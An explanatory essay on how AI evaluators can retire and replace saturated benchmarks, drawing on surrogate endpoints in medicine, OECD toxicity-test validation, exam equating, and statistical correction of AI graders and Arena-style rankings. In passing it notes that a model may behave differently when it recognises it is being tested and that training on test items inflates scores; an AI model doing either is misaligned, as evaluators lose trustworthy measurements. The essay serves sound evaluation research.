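A rule-out test that the best models pass can still rule out danger in smaller ones. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) reports that the model was much less able to perform cybersecurity tasks than the company's Opus models at the time. If a small model fails an easy test of a dangerous skill, its developer can avoid a long uplift study. This helps because new small models appear often, and many of their developers can't afford a panel of experts. The developer still has to give the small model a good scaffold, and should repeat the test if better tools appear.

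Keeping old tests also lets developers compare new models with earlier ones. Anthropic ran some of its older, easier biology tests on Opus 4.6 mostly for this reason. The comparison is useful until scores reach the maximum.

Repeating tests, especially tests of behaviour, can also reveal changes for the worse. In long conversations, Opus 5.5 responded more safely than Opus 5 on biological weapons but less safely on surveillance and influence operations. In tests of agents without the usual extra safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic compared. A company that had dropped those tests because earlier models did well would have missed both declines.

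A saturated test is more likely to give false assurance when it measures safe behaviour than when it measures dangerous ability. Readers can see from high scores on a test of dangerous ability that something may be wrong, but they may take nearly perfect safety scores to mean that the problem is solved. Anthropic built harder tests of its safeguards for Opus 4.6 because the older ones were nearing saturation. Without the harder tests, a model that refused 99% of simple harmful requests might have looked safe even if it would have complied with slightly disguised ones.

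A developer can avoid much of this confusion by keeping old tests out of the case for releasing a new frontier model. It can still publish the scores, with a note that success no longer rules anything out, and keep using the tests to check smaller models and catch regressions. Anthropic instead said it would discontinue its saturated AI research suite. That saves running 30 trials per test on each new frontier model, but it gives up a cheap way to clear weaker models, unless the company keeps the suite ready to run.

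## What a replacement must show before it is trusted

An evaluator who keeps an old test ready to run can go back to it if its replacement turns out badly, but checking the replacement first takes less work. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro after five months because of faults the test had from the start. Researchers in medicine, toxicology and education also replace one measurement with another, and in each field they have worked out what a new measurement must show before people rely on it.

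### Surrogate outcomes in medicine

A drug trial that counts deaths can take years and thousands of patients, so researchers often measure a surrogate endpoint, a result that comes sooner or happens more often. For example, they might measure changes in blood pressure instead of counting heart attacks. In AI evaluation, a set of biology questions used in place of a laboratory trial is also a surrogate.

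In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, drugs that improved a surrogate measure increased deaths. People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress these beats, so doctors expected them to prevent deaths. The trial took patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress and randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo. Journal Watch (1991) reported that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the two drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated.

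Extra heartbeats were associated with a higher risk of death, and the drugs reduced these beats. But the drugs also caused harm in some other way, which the trial couldn't reveal.

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a stricter standard than correlation. Let *S* be a patient's surrogate results so far and *x* the treatment. The death rate must satisfy

rate( death | *S*, *x* ) = rate( death | *S* )

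Patients with the same surrogate results must have the same death rate whichever treatment they get, and the surrogate must also predict the death rate. If both conditions hold, researchers can generally test whether a treatment affects deaths by testing whether it affects the surrogate. Extra heartbeats failed this standard because patients on drugs that reduced them died more often.

A treatment can break the rule by affecting survival without changing the surrogate, for example through a toxic side effect. It can also break the rule by improving the surrogate without affecting the disease, just as training a model on a benchmark's questions raises its score without raising its ability. Suppose two training methods each produce a model that scores 80% on biology questions, but novices succeed in the laboratory 50% of the time with one model and 30% with the other. The questions are then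 a bad surrogate for comparing those two methods, even if novices usually succeed more often with higher-scoring models.

Researchers often turn Prentice's standard into four conditions. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression*, a study of multiple sclerosis, lists them: the treatment improves the outcome, it improves the surrogate, the surrogate and the outcome are correlated, and the treatment's effect on the outcome is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for the surrogate. A small study can meet the last condition by failing to detect a real effect. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* calls Prentice's criteria conceptually important but "of limited usefulness in practice", and describes newer methods.

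Prentice also stressed that a surrogate is valid only for the treatments under comparison. Blood pressure may be a good surrogate for heart disease when researchers compare drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not when they compare drugs that lower cholesterol. Flecainide is the same compound today as it was in 1989, so a finding about it remains useful. But each new AI model is in effect a new treatment, and evidence from last year's models may not apply to it.

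Even in medicine, people apply such findings too broadly. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, argues that doctors wrongly extended the trial's result from patients recovering from heart attacks to people with quite different heart conditions.

AI evaluators have one advantage over medical researchers: they can run both the cheap test and the expensive one on the same model, as many times as their budget allows. A patient who takes a drug can't also show what would have happened on placebo.

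### New toxicity tests

In 1959, the British scientists William Russell and Rex Burch proposed three principles for the humane use of laboratory animals. Replacement means using a method without animals, reduction means using fewer animals, and refinement means causing them less pain and stress. AI evaluators do similar things when they predict a score or run fewer tasks, though mostly to save money. Isolating a cyber test from the internet is a kind of refinement because it reduces the harm that testing does.

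Regulators need separate criteria for judging whether a new test works. The OECD is an intergovernmental body that sets common guidelines for testing chemicals. Its 2005 *Guidance Document on the Validation and International Acceptance* requires a new method to be reliable and relevant. A reliable method gives the same results over time, within one laboratory and between laboratories. A relevant method correctly measures or predicts the effect of interest, for a stated purpose and with stated limits.

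The OECD guidance builds on eight principles from a 1996 workshop in Solna, Sweden. The table pairs each with a possible counterpart for an AI test.

| What a new toxicity test needs | Possible counterpart for an AI test |
|---|---|
| A scientific need and a regulatory purpose | A named decision that the score will inform |
| A stated link between its result and the harm, with limits | Evidence that scores track the outcome, and for which models |
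| A detailed public protocol with decision rules, and independent review | A published scaffold, budget, grading rule and threshold |
| Known variation within and between laboratories | Repeated runs by several teams |
| Results on reference chemicals, preferably under code names | Results on reference models whose names the graders don't know |
| Comparison with existing toxicity data and with the target species | Comparison with the old test and with real use |
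| All supporting data open to review | Results on each item open to reviewers |
| Good laboratory practice | Complete logs and a checked test environment |

Before accepting a new method, regulators also require it to produce data at least as useful as existing methods do, and to protect people or the environment at least as well. This standard is sensible for AI evaluations too, because an evaluator who demands a perfect replacement may keep using a worse test in the meantime.

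An old test can be a poor standard for judging a new one. Regulators accept many long-established toxicity tests without formal validation, and scientists now judge some new methods against them. If AI evaluators judged a corrected benchmark against SWE-bench Verified, the corrected one would look worse wherever it disagreed with a faulty task. Under the OECD guidance, a new method can be shown to relate either to an existing test or to effects in the target species. When an AI benchmark has known faults, evidence that its replacement predicts results in use should count for more than agreement with the old scores.

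A reference chemical also behaves the same way each time a laboratory uses it, whereas a reference model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. The model's developer may withdraw it, and even if it stays available, it will soon be much weaker than the models evaluators most need to assess.

Toxicologists can revise their validation guidance slowly. According to ESTIV's *Update to OECD Guidance Document 34 on the validation of methods* (2026), a programme note for a toxicology congress, experts are revising the guidance after 20 years and expect to finish in 2027. AI evaluators have less time, because a benchmark can stop being useful in little more than a year.

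One planned addition to the guidance covers "defined approaches", which combine results from several methods using a fixed procedure. This would suit AI safety tests, where a developer could decide before testing how to combine biology questions, expert opinions and uplift studies.

### Equating exam scores

Exam boards write new versions of their tests because candidates learn the old questions. The versions are never exactly equal in difficulty, so the boards use equating, a statistical conversion that makes scores on different versions comparable. In linear equating, a score *x* on the old version corresponds to this score on the new one:

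new mean + ( new SD / old SD ) × ( *x* − old mean )

The standard deviation (SD) measures how spread out the scores are. If the old version has a mean of 60 and an SD of 10, and the new one has a mean of 54 and an SD of 12, a score of 70 on the old version corresponds to 54 + 1.2 × 10 = 66 on the new one.

The conversion works if equally able groups take the two versions, which exam boards can arrange by assigning the versions at random. If the groups differ, the boards can include some of the same questions, called anchor items, in both versions. Suppose this year's candidates average 4 points less on the new version than last year's did on the old one, but 3 points more on the anchor items. The new version is then probably about 7 points harder.

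Equated scores are interchangeable only if both versions of a test measure the same ability with similar precision, and the same score conversion works for different groups of test-takers. AI benchmarks rarely meet these conditions. Designers usually replace a saturated benchmark to get harder tasks, and they often change the content too. A researcher can estimate which scores on the new benchmark usually correspond to which scores on the old one, but can't treat them as interchangeable.

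Exam boards also have thousands of candidates, whose abilities change slowly from year to year. AI evaluators may have results from only a few dozen models, which aren't a random sample. Leaked anchor items are a problem in both fields. If models have seen the anchor items in training, their scores on those items overstate their ability and make the new test look harder than it is.

### Weak links between benchmark versions

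Costa shows how little evidence supports some links between old and new AI benchmarks. The estimate that a twofold gap on METR's old task suite became a 2.3-fold gap on the enlarged one comes from fitting this line to seven models:

log₂( new time horizon ) = *a* + *b* × log₂( old time horizon )

The growth rate stays the same only if *b* is 1, but Costa's estimate was 1.206. At that value, models whose time horizons doubled every seven months on the old suite would seem to double every 5.8 months on the new one. Four doublings on the old suite, a 16-fold gain, would become a 28-fold gain on the new one. Given the uncertainty in *b*, the true figure could be anywhere from 17-fold to 47-fold.

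No single model accounts for this result. When Costa left out each model in turn, *b* stayed between 1.13 and 1.28. The calculation treats the old time horizons as exact, but they were estimates too. Random errors in them would tend to flatten the line, so the real difference between the suites could be larger.

The choice of scale also affects *b*. Costa compared six models on MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. On the percentage scale, *b* was 1.31, which suggests that gaps between models grew. On the log-odds scale, it was 0.98, which suggests that every model's score fell by about the same amount. With logarithms of the percentages, it was 1.98.

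The same scores can support both descriptions. Suppose the new test lowers every model's log-odds by 1. Two models that scored 80% and 90% on the old test would score about 60% and 77% on the new one. The gap grows from 10 points to 17, although the log-odds fell equally for both. An analyst who joins the two series has to choose a scale, and that choice affects how fast progress appears to be. MMLU-Pro also changed the questions, the number of answer choices and the amount of reasoning required, so Costa treats the comparison as a stress test rather than proper equating.

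Both comparisons were too small to detect modest distortions. Each had an 80% chance of detecting a departure of about 25% from *b* = 1. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% departure would take 23 models for the MMLU comparison and 31 for METR's, if the noise and the spread of scores stayed the same.

Evaluators could get by with fewer models if they chose them well. The standard error of *b* is roughly

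noise / ( spread of old scores × √(number of models − 1) )

Doubling the spread therefore helps about as much as using four times as many models. Evaluators can increase the spread by including older and weaker models, which are often cheap to run. Costa recommends testing the same panel of open-weight models repeatedly. Anyone with a copy can run these models, so their developers can't withdraw them. But none of the 35 open-weight models in Costa's sample had a METR time horizon.

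### Checks for an AI replacement

A replacement should lead to the same decisions as the old test, except where the old test was probably wrong. Similar average results don't guarantee this. If two safety tests each flag 20 of 100 models, but only 12 models appear on both lists, the tests give different results for 16 models.

The old and new tests agree on 84 of the 100 models, but two unrelated tests that each flagged a fifth of the models would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this. Here it is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. A safety team should look most closely at the eight models that only the old test flagged, because relying on the new test could mean releasing them without safeguards.

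Evaluators should also build the replacement using older models and test it on newer ones, since methods that choose a subset of tasks using weaker models often give large errors on stronger ones. Zeng and Papailiopoulos did this with 27 models when they tested BenchPress on new releases. Hiding scores at random isn't enough, because later models can then help predict earlier ones. For agent tests, evaluators should also check the replacement on scaffolds that weren't used to build it.

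A replacement's error matters most near the threshold. Suppose a company treats a model as safe if it would score below 50% on the full test, and the replacement estimates that score with a standard error of 3 points. If the company wants at most a 5% chance of clearing a model that would score exactly 50%, it should clear only models with estimates below 50 − 1.645 × 3, or about 45%. A model with a slightly higher estimate should take the full test. The standard error should be measured on models that score close to 50%, because errors there can be larger than the average over all models.

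It is harder to show that a replacement rarely misses a dangerous model. Even if the replacement caught every dangerous model in a trial, the trial would need to include 59 of them to show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 5%. Nobody has 59 such models, so a company should leave a wide margin and keep other evidence in its safety case.

Someone should audit the new test's tasks before recommending it. A random sample is enough to find widespread faults. If 30% of the tasks are broken, careful reviewers of 50 random tasks will almost certainly find at least five broken ones. Engineers spent roughly two hours per task when Scale AI repaired SWE-Bench Pro, and at that rate the audit would take about 100 hours.

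To check whether developers could inflate their scores by training on a test, evaluators can train a model on some of the test's items, then test it on those items, the remaining ones and newly written ones. If the score rises by 20 points on the items used in training but by only 2 on new ones, developers could inflate their results this way. A rise on both is harder to interpret, because the model may have gained a real skill or just got used to the format. Evaluators can tell the two apart by checking whether the model also does better at the work the test is meant to represent.

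Evaluators should run the old and new tests side by side for a while, starting before the old one is saturated. Once all the leading models score 97% to 99% on the old test, they can't use those models' results to work out how scores on the two tests relate. The overlap also gives evaluators time to find out why the tests give conflicting results for a model. If the old test is dangerous to run or badly contaminated, they may have to accept a shorter overlap and a weaker link between the two sets of scores.

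Finally, a replacement needs a review date, because the evidence that it works gets weaker as models change. For a test of frontier models, a review after six months would be reasonable. It should come sooner if the test items leak or if a new model does much better than any model used to check the test.

Checking everything could take longer than some benchmarks last, so the effort should depend on what is at stake. The OECD guidance similarly lets the extent of validation vary with a test's purpose. A developer choosing between two prompts mainly needs to know that the cheaper test usually gives the same winner as the original, while a company using a test to justify releasing a model without safeguards must show much more.

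### AI graders in place of human ones

For tests with open-ended answers, the replacement is often a new grader. Experts charge a lot to mark essays, legal memos or laboratory plans, and a language model can mark thousands of them cheaply. But the model may give scores that are too high, or may favor long answers or answers in the style of related models. Grading more answers won't correct these biases.

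Evaluators can begin by having people mark a random sample of the answers and comparing those marks with the AI grader's. They should also measure how often two people agree. If two experts agree on only 85% of answers, an AI grader that agrees with one of them 85% of the time is about as consistent as another expert. The AI grader can still be worse for estimating an average score, because the experts' errors may partly cancel out while the grader's are all too high or all too low.

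Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method introduced in 2023, uses the sample to correct the AI grader's average. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, describe it as a way to combine a small set of human labels with predictions for a much larger set. For a pass rate, the formula is

corrected rate = AI grader's rate on all answers + average of ( human mark − AI mark ) on the sample

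Suppose an AI grader passes 72% of 2,000 answers. Humans also grade 200 of these answers, chosen at random, and the share they pass is 5 percentage points lower than the share the AI grader passes on the same 200. The corrected pass rate is 72 − 5, or 67%.

The corrected rate can differ from the human rate on the sample. Suppose the AI grader passed 74% of the 200 sampled answers and 72% of the full set, while humans passed 69% of the sample. The sample was probably a little easier than the full set, so the corrected rate is 67% instead of 69%.

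The standard error of the corrected rate has two parts:

√( variance of AI marks / all answers + variance of differences / sampled answers )

The AI marks have a variance of 0.72 × 0.28, or about 0.20. If the differences have a variance of 0.09, the standard error is √(0.20/2,000 + 0.09/200), or about 2.3 percentage points. With the human marks alone, the standard error would be √(0.67 × 0.33 / 200), or 3.3 points. Humans would have to mark about 400 answers to reach 2.3 points without the AI grader, so the grader saves about half their work.

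A variance of 0.09 means the AI grader is fairly accurate. For example, the grader could have passed 14 answers that the humans failed, and failed 4 that the humans passed. The 10 extra passes would account for the 5-point bias, and the 18 disagreements for most of the variance.

Using the AI grader without a correction would be worse than using fewer human marks. The grader's uncorrected 72% has a standard error of only 1.0 point, so the usual 95% interval would run from 70% to 74% and leave out the corrected rate of 67%. Grading 20,000 answers would make that interval much narrower but no more accurate. The corrected rate's standard error would fall only from 2.3 points to 2.1, because most of the remaining error comes from the 200 human marks.

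Evaluators can also use these numbers to work out how many human marks they need for a decision. If the pass mark is 70%, a corrected rate of 67% with a standard error of 2.3 points isn't enough to show that the model falls short. The standard error would have to be 1.5 points for the 3-point gap to equal two standard errors, which would take about 725 human marks with the AI grader or about 980 without it.

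A poor grader can make the estimate less precise. If the differences had a variance of 0.25, the standard error would be 3.7 points, more than with human marks alone. A later version of the method reduces this risk by giving the AI grader's information a weight, λ:

corrected rate = human rate on sample + λ × ( AI rate on all answers − AI rate on sample )

Setting λ to 1 gives the original formula, and setting it to 0 removes the AI grader's effect. The best λ depends on how closely the two sets of marks agree. In the example above it is about 0.76, which gives a corrected rate of 69 + 0.76 × (72 − 74), or 67.5%, with a standard error of 2.2 points.

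The correction works only if the human sample represents the answers being graded. If people mark only the 200 hardest answers, the difference they find between their marks and the AI grader's may not apply to the rest, or to another model. Suppose the AI grader gives model A 72% and model B 69%, but overstates A's rate by 5 points and B's by 1. The corrected rates are 67% and 68%, which puts B ahead. Evaluators therefore need human marks for each model they compare.

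Saved answers from earlier models also need to be scored again when the grader changes. Costa cites research in which the same answers got different scores after researchers replaced the AI grader. A company that updates its grader between two model releases could mistake the change in grading for progress. It can avoid this by having both the old and new graders score a set of the saved answers.

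Human marks can be wrong too. Prediction-powered inference estimates what the average human marker would have decided, so it keeps any mistake that most markers make. A small sample of human marks, like a small subset of tasks, will tend to miss rare failures. An evaluator looking for dangerous answers should have people check everything the AI grader flags and a large random sample of what it passes.

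### Ranking models with fewer human votes

Many public rankings use votes instead of marks. On Arena, a website that ranks models, users see two answers to the same question and vote for the better one. The votes can leave a model's rank very uncertain. Sargent and colleagues report that in October 2026 the top model on Arena's mathematics leaderboard could have been anywhere from 1st to 29th.

They developed a method called PP-Rank, which adds an AI judge's predictions to the human votes. It gives each model a strength, *β*, using the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that people prefer model *i* to model *j* is

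1 / ( 1 + *e*^(*βⱼ* − *βᵢ*) )

Voting sites don't show every pair of models equally often. They may favour close contests or strong models, and they change their choices as votes come in. PP-Rank therefore divides each vote's contribution by the chance that the site would show that pair. A vote on a pair with a 1% chance of appearing counts ten times as much as a vote on a pair with a 10% chance. The large weights on rare pairs make the results noisy, so PP-Rank uses the AI judge's predictions to reduce the noise. As in the pass-rate example, the human votes correct the judge's bias.

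Sargent and colleagues tested PP-Rank on a collection of about 64,000 prompts, each with answers from ten models. They averaged the predictions of ten AI judges and treated the result as a single judge. Each of 1,000 simulated trials had 10,000 votes and another 30,000 prompts that had only the judge's predictions. The table compares PP-Rank with a method that used the same votes but no AI judge.

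| Result | Votes alone | PP-Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared error of the strengths | 0.0112 | 0.0072 |
| Average width of the confidence intervals | 0.341 | 0.276 |
| Trials that put all ten models in the right order | 28.6% | 35.7% |

The squared error fell by 36%. This error shrinks in proportion to the number of votes, so the other method would have needed about 15,600 votes to do as well. In a separate test, where the site concentrated on finding the best model, PP-Rank identified it with enough confidence in 74% of trials, compared with 52% using votes alone.

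The AI judge was unreliable by itself. Sargent and colleagues calculated 90% intervals for the difference in strength between every pair of models. Under each of the four rules they tried for choosing which models to show, the judge-only interval for at least one pair never contained the true difference. With PP-Rank, the worst pair's interval contained the true difference in 87% to 88% of trials. An earlier method combines votes and predictions but assumes that the site chooses pairs without regard to past votes. Under two of the rules, its interval for the worst pair never contained the true difference.

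The "human" votes in this experiment came from another AI model, which scored each answer and voted for the higher-scoring one. The results are good evidence that the statistical method works, but not that an AI judge would save as many real votes. People might disagree with the judge more often than the simulated voters did, and the savings depend heavily on the judge's quality. In a fully artificial test with four models, PP-Rank cut the cost of evaluation by 53% with a perfect judge, 14% with a mediocre one and 0.2% with a useless one, at about the same precision.

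Sargent and colleagues also prove that if human preferences vary at all, and the chance that the site shows voters some pair of models approaches zero, no well-behaved method can keep estimating that pair's win rate with the usual precision. A better judge lets a site collect fewer votes on each pair, but the site can't stop asking people altogether.
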